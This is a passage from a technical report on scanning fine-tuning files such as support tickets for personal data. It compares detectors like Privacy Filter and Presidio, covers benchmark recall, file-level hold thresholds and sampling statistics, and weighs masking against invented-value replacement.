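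The final output lists "Ben Morgan" as a private person at characters 0 to 10 and "12 3rd St." as a private address from character 20. OpenAI's printed example puts the end of the address at 31, although the sentence has only 30 characters. This one-character error doesn't affect whether the gate should hold the file, but it could matter to a program that uses the positions to replace text.

Privacy Filter applies its categories more broadly than their definitions suggest. OpenAI defines a private date as one that identifies a private person, such as a date of birth. But in the sample email published with OpenAI's announcement, the model masks a product's launch date and labels a project file number as an account number. A support company could reasonably expect it to flag delivery dates and order numbers too. The company can't correct this by editing a list, because Privacy Filter learned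 its categories in training and needs further fine-tuning to change them.

The model also uses limited context to label each token, even though it accepts inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. In each layer, a token can draw on 128 tokens on either side. Information can pass further from layer to layer, but if all eight layers have the same window, it can travel at most 8 × 128 = 1,024 tokens. OpenAI tested conversations in which a user says that "marigold" will stand for an electricity account number and gives the number much later. Privacy Filter found fewer of these numbers as the distance grew. OpenAI thinks this is probably because the training data had too few such cases, but with a 1,024-token limit, an announcement further back could not affect the label anyway.

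### Prompted language models

A general-purpose language model can do the same job from written instructions. HKU SPACE's *Model-agnostic PII detection with LLMs*, by Christophe Dupuy and Rahul Gupta of Amazon, describes such a detector. Its prompt defines 15 categories in one line each, lists things not to report, may include a few examples, and ends with the record to scan. The model returns a list of items, each with a category and the exact text found, such as "82 Oak Street".

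An ordinary program then has to turn this answer into spans. Language models are bad at counting characters, as *Building custom entity recognition models*, a guide from the Norwegian welfare agency NAV, also warns. Amazon's detector therefore searches the original text for each value rather than asking the model for its position. It also corrects category names, because models often write something close to the requested label, such as EMAIL for CONTACT_INFO. If it can't match a label to any category, it marks the item as unknown.

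Searching for the value can introduce new errors. If the model correctly reports a customer called May, a simple search will also find the month in "delivery on 3 May". If the model alters a value while copying it, perhaps by correcting a name's spelling, the search may find nothing. A gate should still treat the value as a finding and hold the record, since the model probably reacted to something real.

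The main advantage of a prompted model is that a company can add a category by writing a definition into the prompt, while a token classifier would need new training examples. But prompted models are usually slower. In Amazon's tests, they took between 0.43 and 15.31 seconds per record. The support company's 50,000 tickets would therefore take between six hours and almost nine days, assuming they are about as long as the test records. Privacy Filter, a token classifier, took 2.15 seconds per record on a cheaper machine, so a token classifier isn't always faster than a small prompted model.

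Sending the tickets to an outside provider's model would also disclose the data that the gate is supposed to protect. Presidio has an experimental detector that prompts a language model, which is off by default. Microsoft's *Language Model-based PII/PHI Detection (Experimental Feature)* explains how to run it with a cloud model or a local one.

A model can also label each document as containing personal data or not, which is simpler than listing every item. *RefinedGAW* (2026) describes a collection of German academic web pages in which a 4-billion-parameter model recorded 18 properties of each document, including whether it contained personal data. Annotating the whole collection took about 2,000 hours of computing on H100 processors. A yes-or-no label is enough for a check that holds or removes whole documents, but it doesn't show a reviewer which words led to the label.

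### What training files add to ordinary text

Fine-tuning files often use the JSON Lines format, with one record per line and each conversation stored as a list of messages. JSON writes a line break within a message as a backslash followed by the letter n. If a customer put a ZIP code on a new line, the raw file contains `\n90210`. The n directly precedes the 9, so there is no word boundary between them, and Presidio's ZIP code pattern doesn't match. The scanner should decode each record before searching the text.

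The scanner should also process the decoded messages together. Suppose an agent asks for the customer's ZIP code and the customer replies with only "90210". A scanner that processes each message separately gives the five digits a score of 0.01 because they have no context. Passing the agent's question to Presidio as context raises the score to 0.4. The report should still record which message each finding came from, since personal data in a response is a direct training target.

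Some table columns, such as a column of Ms and Fs, mean nothing without their heading. In *Detecting Contextually Sensitive Data with AI*, Telkamp, Rabier and colleagues (2025) give a language model a column's heading and five sample values, and ask it to choose one of 27 types of personal data or none. They then give it the headings and five rows of the whole table, and ask it to rate each suspicious column as non-sensitive, moderately sensitive or highly sensitive. An address column can then get a low rating next to a column of organisations but a high one next to patients' names. However, five rows may not include exceptions, such as the one home-based sole trader in a list of companies.

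**Credentials.** Support tickets and internal documents can contain passwords and access keys, particularly where people paste in code. Some keys are easy to find because the service that issues them adds a fixed prefix. For example, a rule in Debian's *gitleaks.toml*, a configuration file for the secret scanner Gitleaks, finds access tokens for the code-hosting service GitLab by looking for "glpat-" followed by 20 characters. Passwords have no such prefix. The Moltbook search looked for text following the word "password" or an abbreviation of it, so it would have missed the password in LatticeFlow AI's database address, which contains neither.

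Another approach is to measure how random a string looks. A Gitleaks configuration from Leipzig University includes a setting for minimum entropy, which the program computes from the share p of each character in the string:

entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

The word "password" has eight letters, with only the s repeated, and an entropy of 2.75. A string of 20 different characters has an entropy of log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3. A minimum of 3.5 would separate the two, but it would also exclude every eight-character password, since their entropy can't exceed 3. Hashes and random-looking order codes would still cause false alarms.

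**Identifiers used by one company.** A general scanner cannot recognise EMP-3847, an example from LatticeFlow AI's test, as an employee number. In Presidio, a company can add a pattern for "EMP-" followed by four digits. According to Microsoft, it can also supply a deny list of terms that always count as personal data and an allow list of terms that never do. The support company's allow list might include its own helpdesk number, which probably appears in thousands of tickets. A deny list of all customers' names would be effective, but the list itself contains personal data and needs protection.

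The same type of personal data can be private in one sentence and harmless in the next. *ReCoPII* (2026) presents 1,857 documents in which each item is labelled as one to mask or one to keep. The labels say to mask 1,233 email addresses and keep 1,653, but to mask 2,667 names and keep only 58. A scanner that reported every name in these documents would almost always be right, but more than half of its reports would be wrong if it did the same with email addresses.

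The type of document can help show whether the personal data in it is private. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes how the developers of the Olmo 3 language model screened a pool of 160 million PDFs for private documents to remove. One model read the first page of each PDF and judged whether it contained sensitive identifiers or linked sensitive information to a person. A smaller model classified the document by type from its first 5,000 characters. The developers then wrote rules based on whether people normally publish that type of document, so a bank statement would be removed even if the name and employer on it also appeared in a public document. This method can't detect a sensitive appendix to a document that begins harmlessly.

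Some information is sensitive even though it isn't about any one person. Telkamp and colleagues give the example of hospital coordinates in a war zone. Their system looks up the relevant country's data-sharing rules and includes them in the prompt. A company could do the same with its own confidentiality policy to find unreleased prices or legal advice, which a scanner for personal data would not flag.

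### From spans to a verdict on the file

The scanner may find thousands of spans, which the gate has to reduce to one of three outcomes: allow, hold or refuse. It usually judges each record first. LatticeFlow AI's test flags a record that contains a full name together with a contact detail, but not one that contains only a name. A card number or a password is enough by itself. *Dolma* (2024), which describes a training set of 3 trillion tokens, uses a count instead. The developers masked email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses on web pages that contained up to five of them, and removed pages with six or more because they reasoned that such pages probably contain other personal data. In support tickets, that rule would remove long email threads that repeat a signature, because six copies of the same signature count as six items.

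The scanner then combines the results for each record into a result for the file. LatticeFlow AI scores each clean record 1 and each flagged record 0, then takes the average. If 500 of the support company's 50,000 tickets contain personal data, the file scores 0.99, which makes it look almost clean. The average also gives a ticket with a working password the same weight as one with a name and an email address.

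Thresholds for whole columns can hide even more. Amazon's cloud service can be set to label a table column as containing telephone numbers only if they appear in a chosen share of the rows. AWS's *Detect and process sensitive data* uses 10% as its example. At that threshold, if 8% of the support company's tickets contained a telephone number, the column would get no label despite 4,000 affected tickets. In Purview, the built-in classifications require matches in at least 60% of a column's values, according to Microsoft's *System classifications supported in Data Map*, and users can't change this. Such thresholds make sense for a catalogue that describes what each column is for, but not for a check that has to find individual rows containing personal data.

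The opposite policy, holding the file if even one record is flagged, causes too many false alarms in large files. Suppose the scanner wrongly flags only one clean record in 10,000. The chance that it flags at least one record in a completely clean file of 50,000 is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

The gate would hold almost every file of that size, and reviewers would soon learn to approve them without looking. A better policy sets different thresholds according to how reliable a finding is and how much harm the item could do. The support company might choose these:

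| Finding | Threshold | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Access key with a known prefix, or a card number that passes the Luhn check and has a card-related word nearby | 1 record | Refuse |
| Full name with a contact detail | 1 record | Hold |
| Name alone, or a number with only weak context | More than 50 records | Hold |
| Anything below these thresholds | | Allow |

If a file meets several of these conditions, the strictest outcome applies. An untreated export of support tickets would nearly always be held or refused, as it should be. The figure of 50 matters mainly for files that someone has already cleaned. The company could set it by running the scanner on a hand-checked sample and counting the remaining false alarms.

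The thresholds are meant for scans that read every record. AWS also lets users save money by scanning only a sample of rows, which works well for finding out what a column usually contains but often misses rare items. If three tickets contain passwords and the scanner reads a random tenth of the file, the chance of missing all three is 0.9³, or about 73%.

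## How much personal data scanners miss

Published recall figures for personal-data scanners range from 10% to 100%. Much of that spread comes from differences in the test text, since OpenAI's Privacy Filter alone has scored both 10% and 98%. A company therefore can't rely on a benchmark for the miss rate on its own training file. But benchmarks show which texts and types of item cause the most misses, and the company can then check a sample of its own file by hand.

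### How testers count a hit

To measure how much a scanner misses, a tester runs it on text in which someone has already marked the personal data, then compares the two sets of spans. The result depends on how the tester scores partial matches. If the marked address is "12 3rd St." and the scanner reports only "3rd St.", counting words gives two out of three found, accepting any overlap gives a hit, and requiring an exact match gives both a miss and a false alarm. Overlap is enough for a check that only holds back files containing personal data, but a program that masks what the scanner finds would leave the house number visible.

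Many testers combine precision (P) and recall (R) into a single score called F1:

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

A scanner with 41% precision and 80% recall has the same F1, about 54%, as one with 80% precision and 41% recall. The second would leave almost three times as much personal data in the file, so a buyer who sees only F1 should ask for recall.

The counting rule can change a score considerably. OpenAI reports two F1 scores for the same Privacy Filter output on CredData, a collection of program code containing passwords and access keys: 84.2% when counting tokens and 61.7% when counting exact spans.

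Errors in how the test data was marked also affect scores. PII-Masking-300k is a large set of machine-written records in six languages. When OpenAI had a language model review Privacy Filter's apparent false alarms on it, the model judged about 10,000 to be real personal data that the dataset had left unmarked. Human reviewers checked 100 of these decisions and agreed with all of them. Removing these cases raised precision from 94.0% to 96.8%. OpenAI tried the same review on the apparent misses, but the model agreed with people only 85% of the time, so OpenAI kept counting them as misses.

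A very low score can also result partly from flaws in the test. *PIIBench* (2026) combined ten sources into one test, on which Microsoft's Presidio, the best of eight detectors, had an F1 of 13.9%. Presidio found none of the 23 card numbers, possibly because its checksum correctly rejects about nine in ten invented numbers. *Fine-Tuning Over Architectural Complexity* (2026) now treats these results as historical and uses corrected scores for its comparisons.

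### One scanner on different texts

OpenAI tested Privacy Filter on three public datasets. The third, SPY, contains synthetic medical consultations and legal questions. OpenAI also trained the scanner further on parts of SPY and tested it again. All figures count tokens:

| Test text | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| PII-Masking-300k | 94.0% | 98.0% |
| CredData (passwords and keys only) | 74.7% | 96.5% |
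| SPY, before further training | 41.4% | 79.5% |
| SPY, after training on 1% of its training data | 88.8% | 87.1% |
| SPY, after training on 10% | 96.3% | 96.0% |

On SPY, Privacy Filter initially missed about one in five tokens of personal data, compared with one in fifty on PII-Masking-300k. OpenAI attributes the lower recall to SPY's unusual account numbers. Precision was low largely because SPY labels only the details of the person asking the question. If a patient mentions her doctor's name, Privacy Filter flags it, and this counts as a false alarm. Training on a tenth of the SPY data adapted the model to these labels and raised F1 above 96%.

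Other scanners also do best on text similar to their training data. NVIDIA reports an F1 of 87% for *gliner-pii* on the company's own dataset, which also supplied the scanner's training data, but 70% and 64% on two other datasets. *GLiNER2-PII* (2026) leaves PII-Masking-300k out of its comparison because several public detectors were trained on it. OpenAI states that it did not train on that dataset.

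*Benchmarking OpenAI's Privacy Filter* (Steele, 2026) reports much worse results. Steele works for Tonic.ai, which sells a rival scanner called Textual. The test used more than 500 web pages, health records, legal documents and call transcripts, the kinds of documents Tonic's customers process. With its default settings, Privacy Filter's recall was 10% on web pages and 38% on health records, so it missed most of the personal data in both. Its precision was 77% to 85%, so most of what it flagged was correct. Textual's F1 was between 92% and 99%.

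Tonic had a commercial interest in the outcome and had trained Textual on similar documents with the same kind of labels. One miss in Steele's article is a shop's email address for customer orders, but Privacy Filter is supposed to report only private people's email addresses, and a support company might also want to ignore the shop's address. Other misses are harder to excuse, such as the last four digits of a customer's card in a call transcript. The 10% figure probably overstates how much private information the scanner would miss, but the test is still a strong reason not to assume 98% on real documents.

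Privacy Filter has settings that favour recall. Steele tried 30 combinations on four short examples containing 15 items. The most aggressive settings found 14 of them, but produced five times as many findings and labelled words such as "our" and "please" as people's names. A gate with these settings would hold nearly every file.

Further training worked better, although it took more data than one might expect from OpenAI's experiment. Steele trained the scanner on an equal mix of the four kinds of document. It barely improved with 100 documents. With 500, F1 reached 92% on health records but only 45% on web pages, and with 10,000 the web score was still only 82%. The support company will probably need to label at least several hundred tickets by hand.

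Training on labelled examples has also worked on real people's writing. In *Enhancing the De-identification of Personally Identifiable Information in Educational Data*, Ji, Shen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to find personal data in students' coursework. The model reached a recall of 95.9%.

Stronger general-purpose models also make mistakes. Tonic's *PrivacyBench V2.5* tests whether a system can find the personal data in exported emails, chats and documents and replace it consistently. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 90.1% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 89.9%, while Tonic's own product scored 95.3%. These scores also reflect how well each system replaced the data, so they don't directly measure how much it missed.

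### Missing cues, other languages and odd formats

Privacy Filter relies heavily on nearby words to recognise personal data. OpenAI tested this with about 1,200 short English examples of each of three kinds. In the first, a cue comes before the item, as in "This is my home landline number: 442 222 47571". In the second, the cue comes afterwards, and in the third the number stands alone. Recall was:

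| Type of item | Cue before | Cue after | No cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 100% | 97.4% | 96.2% |
| Name | 99.4% | 95.5% | 88.5% |
| Telephone number | 91.9% | 57.4% | 31.8% |
| Date | 89.4% | 49.6% | 22.0% |
| Password or key | 70.8% | 41.6% | 36.1% |
| Address | 41.4% | 36.8% | 21.4% |
| All types | 86.3% | 70.5% | 58.4% |

OpenAI reports 95.6% recall for what appears to be the same set of English examples with the cue first, so the 86.3% figure may be too low. However, the fall to 58.4% without a cue is far larger than the gap between the two cue-first figures.

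If the support company scanned each message separately, a reply containing only a telephone number would resemble the test without cues, where the scanner missed about two-thirds of the numbers.

Language affects recall less than cues do, at least within PII-Masking-300k, where recall ranged from 93.7% in Dutch to 96.9% in French. In a separate set of synthetic texts, recall was 93.1% in Portuguese, 85.6% in Arabic and 80.1% in Hausa. The gap was wider in simple sentences with the cue first, where OpenAI reports about 72% for Turkish, Indonesian and Arabic, compared with its higher English figure of 95.6%.

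Unusual formats also cause misses. Recall was 63.1% when extra spaces split an item and 67.4% when digits were written out as words, as they might be in a phone transcript. It was still 97.6% when "[dot]" replaced the dots in an email or web address. When items were broken across lines, the main problem was false alarms, which lowered precision to 45.3%. In one example, the scanner reported two pieces of a web address as people's names.

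### Which items scanners miss

Two studies measured Presidio's errors for each type of personal data. Furukawa and Oprea ran it on the medical and legal conversations they had built for their attack, and the results for the two sets were almost identical. Zafar and Nowaczyk (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared 100 tidy synthetic examples with 560 messy ones, which contained typing errors, abbreviations, mixed languages and sentences without punctuation. To count as correct in the table below, Presidio also had to name the right type of item:

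| Type of item | Precision, conversations | Recall, conversations | Recall, tidy text | Recall, messy text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95.2% |
| Person | 69% | 99% | 96.7% | 95.1% |
| Telephone number | 98% | 78% | 80.0% | 76.3% |
| Location | 52% | 53% | 72.5% | 45.7% |
| Date (dates of birth in the last two columns) | 13% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Presidio found nearly all email addresses and names in both studies, but missed many locations. The figures for telephone numbers overstate the problem, because Presidio detected 99% of them in Furukawa and Oprea's conversations but gave about a fifth the wrong label. A wrong label makes no difference if the gate holds the file whatever the label. Wrong labels explain fewer of the location errors, since Presidio left 38% of locations unmarked. These misses matter because cities were among the details that Furukawa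 and Oprea's attack could recover from the fine-tuned model.

Presidio had perfect recall for dates, but only 13% of the items it labelled as dates were correct. The rest included medication quantities and ZIP codes. If the support company set the gate to hold any file with a date in it, order quantities alone might trigger it.

On the messy text, Presidio's overall recall fell from 89.3% to 78.0%, while its precision barely changed. A reviewer who checked only the items it flagged would therefore not notice the drop.

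Running a second scanner helps only if it makes different mistakes. Zafar and Nowaczyk also tested spaCy's entity model by itself, and its recall for people and locations matched Presidio's, as expected, since Presidio uses a spaCy model to find them by default. Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model given written instructions, had different weaknesses. It found 98.1% of street addresses in the messy text but only 77.7% of names. It labelled many card numbers as social security numbers, and for 14 of the 560 examples it returned output that the program couldn't read. A gate should treat unreadable output as a failed scan and hold the file, because recording it as an empty list of findings would make the file look clean.

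Amazon's comparison of nine detectors, republished by HKU SPACE, covers 49,365 records from five public datasets. It counts only exact matches, and only for types of data that both the detector and the dataset cover. F1 ranged from 74.9% for Amazon's Nova Lite 2 to 83.1% for Mistral Large 3, with Privacy Filter at 80.7%. The best and worst detectors were eight points apart on the same text, while Privacy Filter's F1 differed by 41 points between PII-Masking-300k and SPY. Amazon says the detectors all did poorly on dates, scoring about 50%, because it is often unclear where a date begins and ends. One of the open models scored above 95% on social security, financial and identity numbers.

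Tailoring the instructions to each dataset improved the results, as further training did for Privacy Filter. Amazon expanded the instructions with definitions and a few worked examples of each dataset's own categories, such as job titles and cryptocurrency addresses. Mistral Large 3's F1 on those categories rose from 17.3% to 72.7%, and its score on the common types rose to 89.1%.

Scanners also miss some people's data more often than others'. Ji and colleagues cite earlier work in which standard tools missed African, Asian and Pacific names more often than other names. OpenAI warns that Privacy Filter may miss uncommon names and regional naming conventions. A scanner with good average recall can therefore leave some customers much less protected than others, and a company with customers in several regions should measure recall for each region.

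### A perfect score on résumés

In *Redacting Personal Data*, Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues (2026) compared four scanner designs on 100 synthetic résumés, each containing nine items of personal data. The first used only patterns, the second used Presidio, and the other two combined patterns with a model that detects names. The pattern-only scanner found 800 of the 900 items (88.9%), and the other three found all of them.

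The test résumés were much easier to scan than real ones would be. They all had the same layout and averaged 523 characters. The program that generated them chose first and last names from lists of ten, and all four scanners received the applicant's full name in advance. The team also wrote patterns for the formats in its own test text, such as a date after "DOB".

That left one item per résumé for the models to find, the name of a reference. There were only five such names, always in the same place, so the 100 successes were mostly repeats of the same five tests. The result shows that a model can find names that pattern matching can't, but it is very weak evidence of how often the model would miss an unfamiliar name. In Zafar and Nowaczyk's tidy examples, Presidio missed 3.3% of names. Yashwant and colleagues warn that their 100% applies only to these résumés, and expect some misses on real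 text.

The design that used patterns alone found 88.9% of the personal data, but it did not fully clean any of the résumés. The 100 items it missed were the reference names, one in each résumé.

### What would be left in the support tickets

Suppose the support company's 50,000 tickets contain 20,000 items of personal data, and it masks everything the scanner finds. The number left over is 20,000 × (1 − recall). For the recall figures measured for Privacy Filter, that gives:

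| If the tickets resemble | Recall | Items left |
|---|---|---|
| PII-Masking-300k | 98.0% | 400 |
| SPY, before further training | 79.5% | 4,100 |
| Short examples without cues | 58.4% | 8,320 |
| Tonic's health records | 38% | 12,400 |
| Tonic's web pages | 10% | 18,000 |

The mix of items also matters. Suppose the 20,000 items are 9,000 names, 6,000 email addresses, 3,000 telephone numbers and 2,000 locations, and Presidio detects each type at the same rate as in Furukawa and Oprea's conversations. It would miss about 30 telephone numbers and 760 locations. Overall recall would be 96%, but nearly all the missed items would be locations.

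A record is clean only if the scanner finds every item in it. If a ticket has nine items and the scanner has a 98% chance of finding each, independently of the others, the chance of finding them all is

0.98⁹ ≈ 83%

About one such ticket in six would still contain personal data. At 79.5% recall, only 13% of these tickets would be free of it. Ji and colleagues cite an experiment in which a miss rate of 5% left personal data in 94.2% of documents. If misses were independent, this would happen with about 55 items per document, since the chance of catching all 55 is 0.95⁵⁵ ≈ 6%.

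Real misses are not independent. With 88.9% recall and nine items per record, the formula predicts that about 35% of the résumés would have no missed items, but none did, because the patterns missed the same kind of item every time. Misses can also be concentrated in a few records. If a customer's unusual surname appears 40 times in one long email thread, the scanner may miss it all 40 times, leaving fewer affected tickets than the formula predicts. The company can find out which of these applies only by checking its own data.

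Personal data remained in at least one widely used dataset after filtering. DataComp CommonPool consists of 12.8 billion images and captions from the web. Its makers used a program to detect faces so that the download script could blur them. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) audited the dataset in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* and estimate that the program missed at least 100 million real faces. They also found credit-card and passport numbers, and estimate that at least 136,000 images show people's résumés. Users had downloaded the DataComp datasets more than 2 million times when the audit was published.

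CommonPool's makers had measured the face detector's recall at 90.5% before release. At that rate, it would miss about 100 million of a billion faces, so the audit's estimate is what one would expect from a detector that looked fairly good in testing. The card and passport numbers remained because neither of the makers' main privacy measures, face blurring and a service for removal requests, looks for numbers. CommonPool is vastly larger than a fine-tuning file and consists of images, so its counts don't transfer to support tickets. But the same two problems can leave personal data in any file. A detector can miss a small share of a large total, and there can be types of data that nobody set it to find.

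### Checking a cleaned file by hand

Running the same scanner again is a poor check on a cleaned file. It will probably report almost nothing, because any personal data left is what it missed the first time. Someone has to read a random sample of the tickets instead.

Suppose a reviewer reads *n* tickets and finds no personal data in any of them. If a share *p* of all the tickets still contained some, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest fault rate that is reasonably consistent with a clean sample is the one that makes this chance 5%:

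(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 95% confidence, the true fault rate is no higher than about 3/n. For the support company's 50,000 tickets, clean samples of different sizes would justify these conclusions:

| Tickets read, no faults found | Highest plausible fault rate | Faulty tickets in the file |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | Up to 1,500 |
| 300 | 1% | Up to 500 |
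| 1,000 | 0.3% | Up to 150 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Up to 50 |

At one minute per ticket, reviewing the tickets in the last row would take 50 hours. A smaller sample can easily miss the personal data that remains. If 400 tickets still contained an item of personal data, a reviewer who read 100 tickets would find nothing 45% of the time. If the reviewer read 300, that chance would fall to 9%.

The rule assumes that the sample is random and that the reviewer notices every fault. The first 300 lines of an export may all come from the same month or product, in which case a clean result would apply only to tickets like those. If the reviewer misses one faulty ticket in ten, the limit rises from 3/n to about 3.3/n. Finding one faulty ticket in the sample also raises the limit, from 3/n to about 4.7/n, or 1.6% for 300 tickets.

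Sampling is also a poor way to find rare but serious items. If three tickets in the whole file contain a working password, a reviewer who reads 3,000 tickets has only a 17% chance of finding any of them. For passwords and card numbers, the company needs to scan every record with settings that favour recall, even if it samples for everything else.

The same arithmetic can test a claim about recall. Before masking anything, a reviewer marks all the personal data in a random sample, and the company compares the scanner's findings with these marks. If the scanner misses none of 150 marked items, its recall is probably at least 98%, since 3/150 is 2%. If it finds 150 of 200, the estimate is 75%, plus or minus about six points. These limits hold only if the items are independent, so 150 copies of one email signature are little more than a single test.

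### China's pass marks for training data

A company also has to decide how many faults it will accept. China sets numerical limits in a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) (GB/T 45654-2025). The standard took effect on November 1, 2025, and builds on a technical document that the responsible standards committee published in February 2024. It mainly concerns generative AI services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, so a model that drafts support replies may well fall outside its main purpose.

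The standard describes two checks on training data that a provider has already filtered, and the data must pass both:

| Check | Minimum sample | Minimum share that must pass |
|---|---|---|
| People read the data | 4,000 items of each kind, such as text or images | 96% |
| Software tests the data | 10% of the total | 98% |

An item fails if it contains "illegal and unhealthy information", which covers 29 types of risk. Two are violations of privacy and of people's rights over their personal information, but most concern other matters, such as political content, discrimination and trade secrets. An item that contains someone's name doesn't necessarily fail, because a separate rule allows training on personal information with the person's consent. The pass rate is therefore a broad measure of data quality and can't be compared directly with a scanner's recall.

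A 96% pass mark would be very lenient for leftover personal data. It would allow up to 160 faulty tickets in a sample of 4,000, or about 2,000 in the support company's whole file. If the scanner had left personal data in 400 of the file's tickets, the sample would contain about 32 of them and the file would pass with 99.2%. A sample of this size can support a much stricter limit. If reviewers read 4,000 tickets and found no faults, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 38 faulty tickets in the whole file.

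The software check has a higher pass mark but isn't necessarily stricter. If the software detects only half of the faulty items, a file with 4% faulty items will appear to have 2% and barely pass. A company that copies this check would need to know its scanner's recall on its own data to choose a sensible threshold.

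## What to do with a file that contains personal data

When a scan finds personal data, the company can refuse the file, mask the items, replace them with invented values, train with differential privacy, or let the file through for a documented legal reason. One support ticket shows how these responses differ. A customer writes: "I'm Ruth Okello and I run the only bakery in Millbrook. Order 48213 came on 3 May with a cracked oven door, two days after our kitchen fire. Please call 555-0142." The agent's reply is what the model learns to write:

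| Response | What the run trains on |
|---|---|
| Refuse | Nothing |
| Mask | "Hello PERSON, I'm sorry about the oven door. We'll send a new one to LOCATION and call PHONE first." |
| Replace | "Hello Clara, I'm sorry about the oven door. We'll send a new one to 31 Station Road, Ashby and call 555-0178 first." |
| Differential privacy | The original reply, with a limit on how much this ticket can change the model |
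| Let through | "Hello Ruth, I'm sorry about the oven door. We'll send a new one to 7 Mill Lane, Millbrook and call 555-0142 first." |

### Refusing the file or removing records

Refusal suits items that no reply should contain, such as a customer's password. It is a poor choice for Ruth's ticket, because the company wants the model to learn the apology and the offer of a new door.

The company could instead drop only the tickets that contain personal data. If that left 5,000 of the 50,000, there would still be enough to fine-tune on, but most would be general questions, and a model trained on those wouldn't learn how to handle a damaged delivery.

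Removing some people's data can expose other people's. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) inserted real email addresses into Wikipedia passages, each address exactly once, and fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on them. They sent the model 25,000 prompts, deleted the addresses it produced from the training data, fine-tuned the original GPT-2 XL again, and repeated the same prompts. The new model no longer produced the deleted addresses, but it produced others that the first had not. The prompts stopped producing addresses only after four rounds.

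Deleting a random tenth of the addresses had a similar effect. Training is partly random, so any second run might reveal some new addresses. Borkar and colleagues therefore trained five more models on the full data. These revealed fewer new addresses than the models trained after a deletion. The first model had already assigned the newly exposed addresses unusually high probabilities, so they were probably close to extraction from the start.

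Adding data also raises the risk. A model trained on all the addresses produced 283 of them, while one trained on half produced 57. Every model had seen the same tenth of the addresses, and extraction of those rose more than sevenfold as the team added the rest.

An address can also become extractable later, when the same model trains on similar text. The team found 177 such cases. When they removed the later passages that shared names with those addresses and retrained, all but 10 of the addresses stopped appearing. If the support company fine-tunes its model again on next year's tickets, it should also test for leaks of this year's customer data.

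These experiments cover only email addresses, mostly in one small model. Removal did protect the people removed, so customers have as much reason as before to ask for it. But a company that retrains after such a request needs to repeat its extraction test for everyone still in the data.

### Masking the items

Furukawa and Oprea measured what masking costs. They ran Presidio over their medical and legal conversations, replaced each item it found with a label such as PERSON or DATE_TIME, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B with the same settings as for the original files. They compared the models on four measures:

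| Measure | Medical, after masking | Legal, after masking |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 4.2% higher | 5.3% higher |
| BLEU | 1.6% lower | 7.2% lower |
| Cosine similarity | 0.6% lower | 1.5% lower |
| Replies without leftover labels | 64.3%, down from 100% | 84.8%, down from 100% |

Perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss per token. BLEU counts the short word sequences that a generated reply shares with the real one, and cosine similarity compares the two replies' meaning. All three changed little. The last row covers only tasks that need personal details, such as drafting an email to the user's doctor. On these tasks, more than a third of the medical model's replies contained a label where a name or a date should have been. The true failure rate could be higher, because Furukawa and Oprea counted a reply as usable if it had no labels, even if its details were wrong.

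A model trained on masks writes masks because doing so lowers its training loss. In the masked file, PERSON replaces Ruth's name in both her message and the agent's reply. The model can predict the reply either by copying whatever appears in the name's place in the message or by always writing PERSON after "Hello". Both rules fit the file equally well, so training doesn't favor copying. When the model later receives a message with the real name, copying produces "Hello Ruth", but the fixed rule produces "Hello PERSON".

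Scanner errors can make this worse. If Presidio misses "Millbrook" in the message but masks it in the reply, the example trains the model to write LOCATION even when the message contains the real name. Presidio missed many of the locations in these conversations, so such mismatches were probably common. It also labeled hospitals and law firms as people or dates.

A company can treat the model's output as a template and have an ordinary program replace the labels with the customer's name and address from the order record. This requires more precise labels than Presidio's defaults. For example, PERSON doesn't distinguish the customer from the agent, so the file needs CUSTOMER_NAME and AGENT_NAME instead.

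Another option is to leave the text as it is but exclude personal data from the training objective. The model still gets "Ruth" as input, but it isn't trained to predict her name. *Towards the Anonymization of the Language Modeling* (2025) tested this on BERT-type models, which learn by filling in blanks. On its privacy scale, where 1 is best, the method scored about 0.99. For the largest model, ordinary training scored 0.92, and removing direct identifiers from the data raised that only to about 0.94, while usefulness fell from 0.83 to 0.79. A model that drafts replies might have trouble writing the customer's name, since fine-tuning wouldn't train it to predict names.

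### Replacing items with invented values

Using a different invented name in each ticket should keep the model from writing labels such as PERSON in its replies, because it can predict the name after "Hello" well only by copying it from the customer's message. But the same invented name has to appear in both the message and the reply. If the program changed Ruth to Clara in the message and to Joan in the reply, the model would learn to greet customers by the wrong name. That is worse than writing PERSON, because an agent checking the draft might not notice.

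A replacement program groups the mentions of each person before choosing new values. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (Sadani and Kumar, 2026) describes one that runs on an ordinary computer. OpenAI's Privacy Filter finds the personal data, and the program gives each distinct item one substitute of the same type. Faker, a widely used generator of random values, supplies the substitute email addresses and account numbers. A small language model generates the substitute names, addresses and dates from a prompt with three examples, each pairing a real value with an invented one.

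At first the language model mostly copied its examples. It replaced a Chinese, a Japanese and a German name with "Alice Johnson", one of its three examples. Varying the examples and matching them to each item's language stopped the obvious failures, but the model still used a narrow range of names.

Sadani and Kumar then trained a name-recognition model on 400 English documents, such as invoices and pay slips, and tested it on 100 originals. To keep scanner errors out of the comparison, they used the known positions of all personal data:

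| Training documents | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.7% | 97.4% | 96.0% |
| Masked | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Values from Faker | 98.4% | 49.3% | 65.6% |

The model trained on masked documents had learned to find the masking labels, which the originals did not contain. Recall with invented values was half that with real ones, perhaps because Faker's values differed in format from the originals. Variety mattered more than naturalness. On a smaller set, F1 was 50.6% with Faker's values and 34.6% with the language model's, which read more naturally but varied less.

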